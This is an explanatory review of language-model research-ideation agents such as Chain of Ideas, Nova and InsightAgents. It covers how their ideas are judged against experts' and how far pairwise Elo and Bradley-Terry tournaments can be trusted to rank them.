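# Research ideas from language-model agents: how they compare with experts' ideas, and how far pairwise tournaments can be trusted to rank them

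## What an ideation agent does and how its ideas are judged

Automated research ideation is the use of computer programs to propose new scientific research. Today's programs run on language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Given a topic, such a program searches the published literature and writes a research idea, which is a plan for a study that nobody has yet run, with a problem, a motivation and a method. In *Chain of Ideas*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that arranges papers into a line of successive ideas and extends it. They put the cost of one idea from this agent at about 50 cents.

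Efforts to find research ideas in the literature are older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson proposed that if concepts A and C each appear in papers alongside some concept B, A and C may also be linked. According to *SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023), later work kept to proposing such pairs, often a drug and a disease, until language models made it possible to ask for a proposal in ordinary prose.

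It is unclear whether the agents' ideas are as good as those of expert researchers. It is also unclear how far the rankings used to support that claim can be trusted, since most of them come from people or models comparing written plans rather than research results.

### From a topic to a proposal

An agent here is a program that calls a language model many times, feeding each call's output into the next along with results from tools such as a search engine. An ideation agent does this to produce research ideas. The simplest alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which puts retrieved papers into the prompt before the model writes. Li and colleagues' RAG baseline adds the titles and abstracts of ten related papers to the prompt and asks for an idea.

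The agent in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is deliberately simple, so it shows the usual steps well. The model searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers, and collects up to 120 papers. It scores each one for relevance, for whether it reports experiments and for how likely it is to inspire new projects. Then it writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas on the topic, half of them with ten of the best papers in the prompt. A filter removes near-duplicates, leaving only about 200 ideas. The model expands these into full proposals, drops the few that match an existing paper or need too much labour or hardware, and ranks the rest.

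Studies in this literature often use four earlier agents as competitors, all of them now dated. SciMON (2023) retrieves "inspirations" from past papers and has the model rewrite its idea until no earlier idea is too similar. *ResearchAgent* (2025) drafts ideas from the literature and revises them on the advice of several model reviewers. The AI Scientist (2024) tries to produce a whole paper, including experiments, so comparisons of ideas use only its idea and experiment-design stages. GPT-Researcher (2023) is a general research agent that makes a plan and carries it out with retrieved sources. The models used to run these agents are dated too. Li and colleagues ran every competitor on GPT-4o, which on its own ranked 21st when researchers compared ideas from 24 systems in *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

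The text that counts as an idea has grown longer. Wang and colleagues asked for one sentence. Si and colleagues used a template with a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked test cases and a fallback plan. Li and colleagues' agent writes a motivation, a statement of what is new and a method, and designs the experiment separately.

Reviewers see only this text, and they can mistake good writing for a good idea. Si and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite every proposal, human or generated, in a single style, and the first author checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the two apart were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The agent's proposals still averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ones.

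### The criteria

Judges usually rate an idea on several criteria. The preprint version, *Chain of Ideas* (2024), defines five, drawn from Si and colleagues and from the reviewer guidelines of ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference.

An invented idea shows how they can differ. Language models sometimes make up references. To catch the fakes, researchers would record the eye movements of ten thousand librarians as they check bibliographies, train a model on the recordings, and have it flag any reference that a librarian would look at twice.

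| Criterion | What the judge asks | The librarian idea |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Is the problem or the approach new, and is the difference from earlier work clear? | High: an unusual approach |
| Significance | Is it important, and would others use it or build on it? | Fairly high: made-up references are a real problem |
| Clarity | Is it well written and well organised? | High: the steps are easy to follow |
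| Feasibility | Can someone carry it out with existing technology, and is it free of obvious errors? | Low: someone would first have to make the recordings |
| Expected effectiveness | Is it likely to work better than existing methods? | Low: a fake reference can look perfectly ordinary |

A duller idea, looking up each reference in a library catalogue, would get nearly the opposite marks.

The names of the criteria vary less between papers than their meanings do. Si and colleagues define feasibility as whether a typical computer-science doctoral student could do the project in one to two months with plenty of paid model access but few graphics processors. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) restricts the word to technical feasibility and tells the judge to ignore budget and computing power. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026) includes the likelihood of success, which other papers count as expected effectiveness.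 One of Si and colleagues' reviewers marked down a generated idea because it called for further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. That objection would not count under the rule in *More Than Can Be Said*.

Definitions of significance also vary. *Chain of Ideas* includes whether the approach is unique, so a novel idea can earn credit under both novelty and significance. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by telling the judge to ignore originality and assume that the idea works. Chen and colleagues replace clarity with specificity, which requires concrete technical detail, such as the exact quantity that training should minimise. A fluent but vague proposal could score well on clarity but badly on specificity.

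Judges also give the criteria very unequal weight. In Si and colleagues' reviews, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement (roughly their version of significance) and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. A high overall score from these reviewers is therefore almost no evidence that the project is feasible. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, the ratings of whole systems on all five criteria had correlations above 0.95 with one another. The two results are compatible because the first compares individual reviews and the second compares systems, and a weak system probably loses on every criterion.

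### Why an idea has no answer key

Chen and colleagues point out that a research idea has no reference answer to compare it with. Two good researchers can read the same twenty papers and propose different projects, both worth doing. By contrast, we can run a computer program to see whether it works, or compare a translation with a reference translation.

A possible substitute is to compare an idea with the paper that somebody actually wrote next. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each system only the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a published paper and asking for a new method. They then measured how close each proposal came to the published one, after allowing for the shared topic. Across systems, closeness was essentially uncorrelated with the experts' ratings of overall quality (−0.04). However, the similarity measure was coarse, because proposals resembled the published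 idea (0.935 on average) about as much as they resembled each other (0.933).

Experts' verdicts are also an unreliable standard for judging ideas. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same calculation on papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, gave 71.9%. Si and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the ideas' lack of experimental results.

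### Scores, choices and tests

Anyone judging an idea before it is carried out must rely on proxies for its eventual value, and *IdeaScientist* (2026) stresses that different proxies measure different things. The most familiar proxy is a score on a scale. On Si and colleagues' 1-to-10 scale, a 6 for novelty means that an idea differs notably from existing ones, probably enough for a new paper. *Agentic-Ideation* also uses a 1-to-10 scale, but its 5 or 6 means a standard application of known methods or a minor improvement, so average scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Some reviewers within a study are also more lenient than others, so Si and colleagues also compared the scores each reviewer gave to human ideas with the scores the same reviewer gave to generated ones.

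Programs can also score proposals. Some predict whether a conference would accept the work. Others check whether the cited papers support the proposal's claims, though a trivial proposal could fully pass this check.

Instead of scoring each written idea, judges can choose between two. To compare overall quality, Chen and colleagues asked experts which of two ideas they would rather put time and resources into developing. With this method, judges don't have to agree on what a score of 6 means, and a tournament of many such choices yields a rating for each system. However, the ratings don't show how good the ideas are in absolute terms, because the better of two hopeless ideas still wins. Chen and colleagues let their experts answer "both bad", but the main ranking counts that answer as a draw. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) always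 compares generated ideas with a reference idea written by an expert. Three model judges each vote twice on every criterion, and the generated ideas' win rate becomes part of their score.

Ideas can also be tested directly, by running the experiment or, in mathematics, finding a proof or a counterexample. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, calls this the most direct signal of feasibility, since it shows whether an idea works and not whether it sounds plausible. The distinction matters because *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a gap between apparent novelty and practical feasibility that recurs across benchmarks of generated ideas.

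Testing an idea by experiment also has limits. A method can outperform all the alternatives and still be uninteresting, or it may fail because the experiment was run badly. Si and colleagues tried having an agent write and run the code, but it often skipped or changed steps in the proposed method or in the methods used for comparison, so the results could be misleading.

### What "comparable to experts" compares

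Claims that generated ideas match those of experts rest on quite different human baselines.

Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to each propose one project on one of seven topics within ten days. Each received $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus. The agent got the same topics, instructions and template. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, because neither side's ideas had been tested in experiments and the topics matched exactly. But it measures what a competent researcher produces on request, not their best work. The writers spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 came up with their idea on the spot. On average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so an agent that beats these ideas has beaten roughly the median idea of these researchers.

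Li and colleagues took their human ideas from published papers. Ten AI researchers picked 50 recent papers that interested them, and GPT-4o extracted a topic, an idea and an experiment design from each. The agents then worked on the same topics. This "Real Paper" baseline is harder to beat in one respect, because its ideas had already survived experiments. Li and colleagues give this as the reason their agent trails the baseline on feasibility and expected effectiveness. The baseline does not show what the human authors would have written before they had any results.

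Real Paper may also be too low a bar for novelty. The researchers who chose the papers later judged the ideas on those same topics. Li and colleagues hid the source of each idea, but a judge could still have recognised one from a paper they had picked, and a familiar idea may look less new. The judges also read a model's summary rather than the authors' own proposal. A tie with Real Paper is therefore hard to interpret as a tie with the people who wrote the papers.

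In other studies, experts judge generated ideas without any human ideas for comparison. Chen and colleagues collected over 6,000 comparisons from 105 computer scientists, far more expert judgements than Si and colleagues' 298 reviews, but every idea came from a model or an agent. The comparisons are good evidence of which systems these experts prefer, though even the top-ranked system could be well above or well below a good doctoral student. Scores on a scale help only a little, because experts score each idea against a remembered standard. On Si and colleagues' form, for example, 7 out of 10 means that a major conference would accept the idea, and the 56.1% agreement among their reviewers suggests how much that standard varies between experts.

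## How the Chain-of-Ideas agent turns a line of papers into a new idea

Plain RAG gives the model its papers in no particular order, and Li and colleagues argue that this leads to confused ideas. In their example, which concerns making language models better at solving problems, a RAG baseline retrieved a paper on Graph of Thoughts, a way of prompting a model so that its reasoning forms a network. It also retrieved one on GraphGPT, which trains a model further on graph data, and proposed using parts of GraphGPT inside Graph of Thoughts. Although both names contain the word "graph", the methods have little in common, because Graph of Thoughts doesn't change the model itself.

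The Chain-of-Ideas (CoI) agent, which Li and colleagues first described in October 2024 and published in November 2025, imitates how a person would probably learn a field, by reading its papers in order and noticing what each one fixed in the one before. A language model explains the step from each paper to the next, then proposes the step after that.

### Building the chain

The user supplies a topic, and a model turns it into K search queries, one for the whole topic and the others for particular aspects of it. For each query, the agent builds a separate chain, or branch. It searches Semantic Scholar with the query and takes the top result as the anchor paper. In the problem-solving example, one anchor is Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and evaluates them as it goes.

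From the anchor, the agent extends the chain forward and backward in time. To go forward, it collects the papers that cite the anchor. There may be many, so the agent ranks them with an embedding model, which takes little compute. The model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The agent joins the topic to the anchor's abstract and picks the citing paper whose vector makes the smallest angle with the vector of the combined text. Here it picks Graph of Thoughts. It then repeats the search from the new paper.

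A paper's own references are far fewer, so the agent can choose among them more carefully. A model reads the whole paper and looks for references that the paper builds on directly, compares itself with, or shares a topic with. The most relevant one becomes the previous link. Tree of Thoughts leads back to self-consistency, which has a model answer a question several times and keeps the most common answer. Self-consistency leads back to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

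A chain that runs m papers back from the anchor and n papers forward contains m + n + 1 ideas:

I₋ₘ → … → I₋₁ → I₀ → I₁ → … → Iₙ

In the example, I₋₂ is chain-of-thought prompting, I₋₁ is self-consistency, I₀ is Tree of Thoughts and I₁ is Graph of Thoughts.

The search stops in either direction when the chain reaches a preset length or a model finds no more relevant papers. The backward search also stops at any paper with more than 1,000 citations, because Li and colleagues consider such a milestone a strong starting point for a chain. The model may accept any paper with some reference value for the topic, so a later paper in the chain does not necessarily improve on the one before it, although a citation always links the two.

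In the main experiments, Li and colleagues set the maximum chain length to 5 and the number of branches to 3. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to read the full papers. A sample of 50 chains contained 213 papers, or about 4.3 each. GPT-4o classed about 30% of those papers as being from a different academic field than the topic. Li and colleagues see this as potential for interdisciplinary ideas, but it could also mean that some chains stray from the topic.

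### From the chain to an idea

For each paper in the chain, a language model extracts the main idea, its limitations and its experiments. It also extracts "entities", such as datasets, models and technical terms, and gives a short definition of each. The model then explains how each paper led to the next. For instance, it describes self-consistency as a response to the limits of greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word.

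Next, the model predicts where the field is going. The prompt suggests finding a situation where a method performs poorly, borrowing a solution from another field, or reworking one part of an existing approach. In the example, the model predicts methods that adapt to the problem and use less computing power.

The model writes the idea only after that. In the example, the idea is a "Dynamic Problem-Specific Thought Network". Earlier methods fix the shape of the reasoning in advance as a line, a tree or a graph. The proposed method would analyse the problem, choose a shape to suit it, and change the shape along the way if necessary. This is a sensible but not very surprising generalisation of the four papers.

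The agent then checks the idea for novelty. It retrieves related papers, and a model judges, yes or no, whether the idea is too similar to any of them. The prompt instructs the model to reject an idea only if it "can be considered identical" to existing work. After a rejection, the agent writes another idea, with examples of earlier rejected ideas in the prompt to avoid repeating them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on 100 topics. It needed 1.3 rounds on average, so most ideas passed at the first attempt.

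Each branch now has an idea. A model compares the ideas in pairs, and the agent keeps the one with the highest share of wins. According to the preprint of *Chain of Ideas*, this comparison works like Idea Arena, the tournament in which Li and colleagues evaluated the agent. The agent therefore enters Idea Arena with an idea that has already won a smaller tournament of the same kind, an advantage the RAG baseline lacks.

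Finally, the agent designs an experiment. It gives the model the experiments from the papers in the chain as examples, and the model drafts a plan for the new idea. A second model call reviews the draft for clarity and feasibility, the agent looks up more papers if the review shows they are needed, and the model revises the plan. To save money, Li and colleagues limited the agent to one revision.

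### Which parts of the agent matter

To find out what each part contributes, Li and colleagues removed one part at a time and had GPT-4o compare the reduced agent with the full one in 50 matches. The reduced agent earned 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so a score of 50 means the two versions did equally well. They scored three simpler methods the same way: plain RAG, a prompt telling the model to draft its idea step by step, and the two together.

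| Version compared with the full agent | Novelty | Significance | Clarity | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chain | 41 | 39 | 44 | 49 | 39 | 42.4 |
| Without trend prediction | 40 | 43 | 51 | 53 | 44 | 46.2 |
| Without entities | 46 | 49 | 42 | 47 | 43 | 45.4 |
| Step-by-step prompting plus RAG | 20 | 21 | 40 | 48 | 18 | 29.4 |
| Plain RAG | 8 | 7 | 23 | 44 | 7 | 17.8 |
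| Step-by-step prompting | 4 | 1 | 14 | 25 | 0 | 8.8 |

Removing the chain lowers the scores most, and Li and colleagues conclude that organising papers by how they build on one another is important. But chance alone could produce differences of this size. If two versions are equally good and the judge never declares a tie, the number of wins in 50 matches has a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. Each win is worth 2 points, so the score has a standard deviation of about 7, which ties would reduce somewhat. Scores between 36 and 64 are within two standard deviations of 50, an even result, and every score in the first three rows falls in that range. Averaging the five criteria may not help much, since the judge gives all five verdicts at once on the same pair of ideas.

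Thirteen of those fifteen scores are below 50, which is some evidence that the parts help, but not enough to rank them. Li and colleagues attribute the 51 and 53 in the second row to variability in the evaluation, and drops of three or four points should be treated the same way.

The gap between the agent and plain RAG is much too large to be due to chance. RAG's average is 32.2 points below parity, while removing the chain lowers the agent's score by only 7.6 points, about a quarter as much. These scores are not strictly additive, but converting them to log-odds gives a similar share, about a fifth. Even if the chain's true effect were two standard deviations larger than measured, it would leave a third of the gap unexplained.

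Much of the advantage must therefore come from other parts of the pipeline, which the chainless version keeps. It still predicts a trend, writes the idea in stages, checks it for novelty and can choose between drafts. Adding step-by-step prompting to RAG raises its score from 17.8 to 29.4, which fits this explanation, although the rise could be partly chance. A match between the chainless version and plain RAG would directly measure what the other parts contribute, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

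The agent also has little or no advantage in feasibility, where RAG scores 44, or 48 with step-by-step prompting. Its lead is in novelty, significance and expected effectiveness. GPT-4o seems to rate RAG lower than people do. The human judges in Idea Arena rated RAG 65 points below the agent, which corresponds to RAG winning about 41% of the time.

Li and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the chain. Ratings rose substantially between a length of 0 (five retrieved papers with no order) and a length of 3, kept rising up to 5, then levelled off. They infer that a clear trend matters more than the number of papers, which is plausible because a chain of three papers did better than five unordered ones. But they don't say whether those five were the same papers a chain would have contained, so the benefit might come from choosing better papers rather than ordering them. Giving the agent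 the same chain with its papers shuffled would separate the two effects. Increasing the number of branches from one to four made only a small difference, which they attribute to bad chains being rare.

### The published examples

One of the paper's case studies uses the paper's own topic, generating research ideas with language models. The chain starts with a 2021 system that generates molecules. It continues through an agent that runs chemistry experiments, a system that proposes hypotheses in social science, and ResearchAgent, and it ends with Si and colleagues' comparison of human and generated ideas. The model describes the step from the first paper to the second as a shift from generating molecules to automating research in general, which is generous because the two projects are rather different. The prompt has the model explain how each paper leads to the next, and a fluent model will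 produce an explanation whether or not one paper actually influenced the other.

The idea at the end of this chain is to evolve a population of ideas by keeping the best, combining them and making small changes. Its motivation comes mostly from the last paper, in which Si and colleagues found that generated ideas lack diversity. In this case, the agent might have done about as well with that paper alone.

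A second case study compares the CoI agent's proposal for training medical language models with ResearchAgent's. ResearchAgent proposed further training on Chinese medical texts combined with chain-of-thought prompting, which Li and colleagues consider shallow. The CoI agent proposed training on simulated consultations, repeated feedback from medical professionals, and a module for the model to review its own answers. This plan is more closely tied to named problems, such as factual errors and a shortage of labelled data. But it is meant to reduce the need for human labelling, and it would still require medical professionals to keep reviewing the model's answers. It would also track progress with BLEU, ROUGE and GLEU, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer that gives the wrong dose could still score well.

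Li and colleagues also had the agent generate ten ideas on each of two dangerous topics, the weaponisation of AI and the development of addictive and lethal drugs. They report that all twenty were benign. The ideas on weapons were about ethics, safety and transparency, and those on drugs were about preventing and treating addiction. They attribute this to the safety training of the underlying model and the mostly positive outlook of published papers.

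The last case study, on room-temperature superconductivity, is meant to show that the agent can work across scientific fields. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but known ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. The proposal opens clearly, with a plan to build layered materials that superconduct reproducibly at high temperatures. Within a few sentences, though, the text becomes mostly meaningless, so nobody could carry out the plan. A typical stretch reads "conducting site detailed further room temp adjusting acc pairing suited delegation", and the excerpt continues like this for several paragraphs before it breaks off.

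The agent has no step designed to catch nonsensical ideas. The novelty check only tests whether an idea resembles existing papers, so a nonsensical idea passes. The comparison between branches can only pick the best of the ideas produced, even if all of them are nonsensical.

The readable part also has a problem. Its first example of "remarkable progress" is near-room-temperature superconductivity in carbon-doped H₃S, a compound of hydrogen and sulfur with some carbon added. A team led by Ranga Dias and Ashkan Salamat published this result in October 2020, as Chemistry World recounts. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, over the authors' objections, with a notice titled *Retraction Note* (Snider, Dasenbrock-Gammon and colleagues, 2022). A second paper on the same material stood until 2024, when its own authors withdrew it "wholly" in *Retraction* (Smith, Collings and colleagues,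 2024). Li and colleagues released their preprint about two years after the first retraction. None of the steps they describe includes checking whether a paper has been retracted, so a chain can include a retracted result.

### Other ways to organise the literature

Other researchers have tried planned searches, networks of concepts and graphs of papers instead of a line of papers.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Nova* that searching for papers similar to an idea tends to return little that is new. So Nova has the model first write a search plan, naming the fields most likely to contain something that would make the idea more novel. It begins with 15 short ideas based on one input paper. In each round, it retrieves papers according to the plan, writes ten new versions of every idea and keeps three of each ten. Three rounds turn 15 ideas into 405, which a clustering algorithm sorts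 into 100 groups. Nova develops the idea at the centre of each group.

Hu and colleagues tested the use of literature separately from the rest of the system. With neither planning nor retrieval, the number of unique, novel ideas barely grew after the second round and ended at about 31. With retrieval but no planning, it ended at 44.1. The published version, *NOVA* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the full system produced 3.4 times as many such ideas as the system without its planning framework. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of papers affects how varied the ideas are, but not that it affects how good each one is. The count stopped growing after three rounds. Some of Nova's lead in variety over other agents comes from the clustering, which picks ideas that are very different from one another.

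Hu and colleagues had ten experts pick the best four and the worst four of 20 ideas, five from each of four agents. Nova produced 37.5% of the ideas picked as best and 17.5% of those picked as worst. If the agents were equally good, each would produce 25% of both groups.

*Deep Ideation* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds a network of concepts from 107,443 AI conference papers. It extracts three or four keywords from each paper and links any two that appear in the same paper. This recalls Don Swanson's method from the 1980s, except that a model also reads the papers behind each link and summarises how they relate the two concepts. The agent starts with one keyword, looks at its neighbours, adds one and writes an idea. Once it has four keywords, it replaces one or rewrites the proposal. After each round, a smaller model trained on conference reviews scores the idea for novelty and feasibility.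 If the idea lacks novelty, the prompt suggests a keyword further away in the network, and if it lacks feasibility, a closer one.

Fifty-four researchers rated Deep Ideation's proposals 3.69 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.66 for proposals that a model had extracted from accepted conference papers and 3.31 for those of the best competing agents. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the first two are best read as a tie. In a separate evaluation by model judges, the full system scored 3.82, compared with 3.59 without the trained critic and 3.71 without the stage of swapping and rewriting. These results support revising an idea in response to a critic. They provide little evidence about whether the concept network helps, because Zhao and colleagues never tested the system without it.

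Neither of these studies includes the CoI agent, but Ma and colleagues compare it with their own system, InsightAgents, which arranges papers in a graph. Starting from one paper, InsightAgents follows Semantic Scholar's recommendations for three rounds and collects about 43 papers. A model divides these into lines of research, picks three, and writes an "insight" about each, covering how the work has developed, what it assumes and where progress has stalled. Three "expert" agents, each given one insight, propose research problems, vote on them, and develop a proposal for the winning problem over several rounds. A moderator merges their contributions into one draft, and a critic looks for weaknesses in it.

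Ma and colleagues ran four systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, on 100 topics in natural language processing. They used only the idea stage of AI Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist. In an "offline" version of the test, InsightAgents used a prebuilt graph of papers instead of live search. The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the average ratings on the Elo scale, where the gap between two systems' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins.

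| System | Online, GPT-5.6 Sol | Online, Claude Opus 4.8 | Offline, GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightAgents | 1287.5 | 1262.0 | 1297.2 | 1263.6 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 1071.6 | 1121.6 | 1064.2 | 1114.4 |
| ResearchAgent | 888.0 | 882.1 | 886.4 | 887.8 |
| Chain of Ideas | 752.8 | 734.3 | 752.3 | 734.1 |

The CoI agent came last every time. InsightAgents took between 89.8% and 92.8% of the points in direct comparisons with it. Neither judge preferred the CoI idea on expected effectiveness in any of the online comparisons.

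The test put the CoI agent at a disadvantage, however. Ma and colleagues used the default settings of the published code, with one chain instead of three. The chain had 3.8 papers on average and sometimes only one. They also showed the judges only the agent's final idea, without its experiment design, while the proposals from InsightAgents and ResearchAgent included experiments. The omission probably made a large difference. In the online test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the CoI agent was slightly ahead of ResearchAgent on novelty and feasibility but 451 points behind on expected effectiveness, which is hard to judge without an experiment. That criterion accounts for two-thirds of the gap between their averages. The missing design does not explain the result against InsightAgents, which beat the CoI agent at least 96% of the time on novelty too.

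In Li and colleagues' own tournament, the CoI agent had finished above ResearchAgent. The AI Scientist's rank has varied even more. People ranked the original version last of eight in Idea Arena, but it came second of four in Nova's evaluation. Its successor came second here, with an average of only 1.7 literature searches per idea. The models, settings and judges changed between these studies, so a ranking from one may not hold in another.

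Ma and colleagues also removed parts of InsightAgents and had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the results with the full system on 30 topics. When the experts received plain abstracts instead of insights, the reduced system scored 47.3, where 50 again means parity. When the experts had no retrieved papers and the model wrote the insights from memory, it scored 49.5. With only 30 topics, one standard deviation can be as much as 9 points, so neither score differs measurably from 50. Replacing the debate with a single agent that revised its own draft lowered the average much further, to 33.0, with 19.2 for novelty and 11.7 for expected effectiveness. Ma and colleagues note that proposals written without retrieval cite older work (from 2021 on average, compared with 2026), and that the judge may have favored them for being familiar. Still, their experiment strongly supports rounds of criticism and revision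 but gives almost no support to the graph.

Both judges rated InsightAgents below AI Scientist-v2 on feasibility, often citing its reliance on human annotation and its many components. They differed on clarity. In the online test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave InsightAgents 77% of the clarity points against AI Scientist-v2, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 34%.

To check the model judges, two researchers ranked all four systems' proposals on ten of the topics. They also put InsightAgents first on average. On comparisons between InsightAgents and another system, each model judge gave exactly the same verdict as a human 64% to 65% of the time. The two humans matched each other only 44% of the time, mainly because one declared so many ties. A human and a model preferred opposite proposals in 10% or less of the comparisons. This low rate is limited evidence that the model judges are reliable, because InsightAgents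 won most of these comparisons easily. On novelty, no judge preferred the other system more than 7% of the time, so a judge who always chose InsightAgents without reading the proposals would have contradicted the others just as rarely.

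## How pairwise tournaments turn comparisons into rankings

Many of these studies ask a judge which of two ideas is better instead of asking for a score, in large part because of a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues. To find a way to rank their agent's proposals, they tested several models on 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, for which they had the reviewers' scores and the final decisions. The models did poorly when asked to predict a paper's score or decision directly. Si and colleagues then converted the papers into their proposal template, paired accepted papers with rejected ones at random, and asked which of the two had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

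The advantage did not clearly carry over to new ideas. Si and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the ideas their reviewers had placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 53.3% when comparing ideas and 51.7% when scoring them, while GPT-4o's was 45.0% and 50.0%. The test used at most 74 ideas, which gives a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so none of these results differs measurably from guessing. The conference papers may have been easier because a description of a finished project can hint at how it turned out. Their reviews were also public before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Li and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as their reason for using comparisons in Idea Arena, where GPT-4o is the main judge.

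Later work mostly supports the move to comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgments. Models have also become much better at comparing papers. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models compare 269 pairs of conference papers on similar topics and checked their choices against reviewers' scores. On overall rating, GPT-4o chose the higher-scoring paper 54.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 80.6% and GPT-5 82.0%. Training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on such pairs raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 71.4%. The newest models may have already seen some of the papers or reviews, so their accuracy on unpublished ideas could be lower.

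### Idea Arena

Idea Arena is a round-robin tournament, in which every method meets every other method on every topic. Li and colleagues entered eight methods: the CoI agent, RAG, ResearchAgent, GPT-Researcher, The AI Scientist, Si and colleagues' agent, Real Paper, and SciAgent, a group of cooperating agents that draws on a network of scientific concepts. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so 50 topics give 1,400 pairings. The model judges each pairing twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, which makes 2,800 judgments.

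In each comparison, the model reads the topic and both ideas, writes a short paragraph of reasoning, and gives a separate verdict on each of the five criteria, either a win for one idea or a tie. Li and colleagues instructed the model to ignore the order and length of the ideas, and put all the ideas in the same format beforehand. The model gives no overall verdict. A method's overall rating is the average of its ratings on the five criteria, so a lead in clarity counts as much as an equal lead in novelty.

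In the human version, ten researchers each judged all 28 pairs on five topics, or 140 pairings. Only one person judged each pairing.

### From wins to ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each competitor a number. If one competitor's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins |
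|---|---|
| 14 | 52% |
| 65 | 59% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The first two rows show leads from the human-judged Idea Arena, where Real Paper finished 14 points ahead of the CoI agent and the CoI agent finished 65 points ahead of RAG.

In chess, a player's rating changes after every game by K × (S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the expected result, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points and beating one rated 400 points higher adds 29. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which makes sense for players because their skill changes. A written idea stays the same, so the order of its matches should not affect its rating.

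The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by using all the results at once. It gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)). If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the fitted strengths are those that maximise the log-likelihood:

Σ Wᵢⱼ ln [1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))]

The sum runs over every ordered pair of competitors. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale. For example, if A beats B in 30 of 50 matches and there are no other competitors, the difference in strength is ln(30/20) = 0.405, or about 70 Elo points.

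The model's fitted strengths make each competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number. In a complete round-robin, the competitor with more wins therefore always has the higher rating, so fitting the model to Idea Arena would give the same order on each criterion as counting wins. The model is more useful when competitors face different opponents, as in Ideation Arena, where Chen and colleagues paired systems at random.

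Ties usually count as half a win for each side, which pulls ratings together. Suppose A wins 20 matches, B wins 10 and the other 20 are ties. A's share is 60%, a lead of 70 points. Without the ties, A's share is 67%, a lead of 120 points. Two judges can therefore agree on which method is better but produce quite different gaps because one declares more ties.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much chance affects the ratings. They draw a new set of comparisons at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats and keeping the set the same size. They refit the ratings to it, repeat the process many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 such sets. They also refitted the ratings 200 times using only half of the experts, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the ranking based on all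 the experts.

Li and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for their ratings, but we can estimate the uncertainty roughly. If eight methods are about equally strong and each pair is compared 50 times, the difference between two ratings on one criterion has a standard deviation of about 25 points. A lead of 14 points could easily be due to chance, while a lead of 65 probably isn't. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because each idea is used in seven comparisons and one unusually good idea affects all seven. A bootstrap that resamples whole topics instead of single comparisons would account for this.

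### Choosing the matches

A round-robin takes many comparisons when there are many competitors. Si and colleagues' agent had about 200 ideas to rank on each topic, which would have taken 19,900 comparisons. They used a Swiss tournament instead, another method from chess. Each round pairs ideas with similar scores, and the winner of each pair gets a point. Five rounds take about 500 comparisons.

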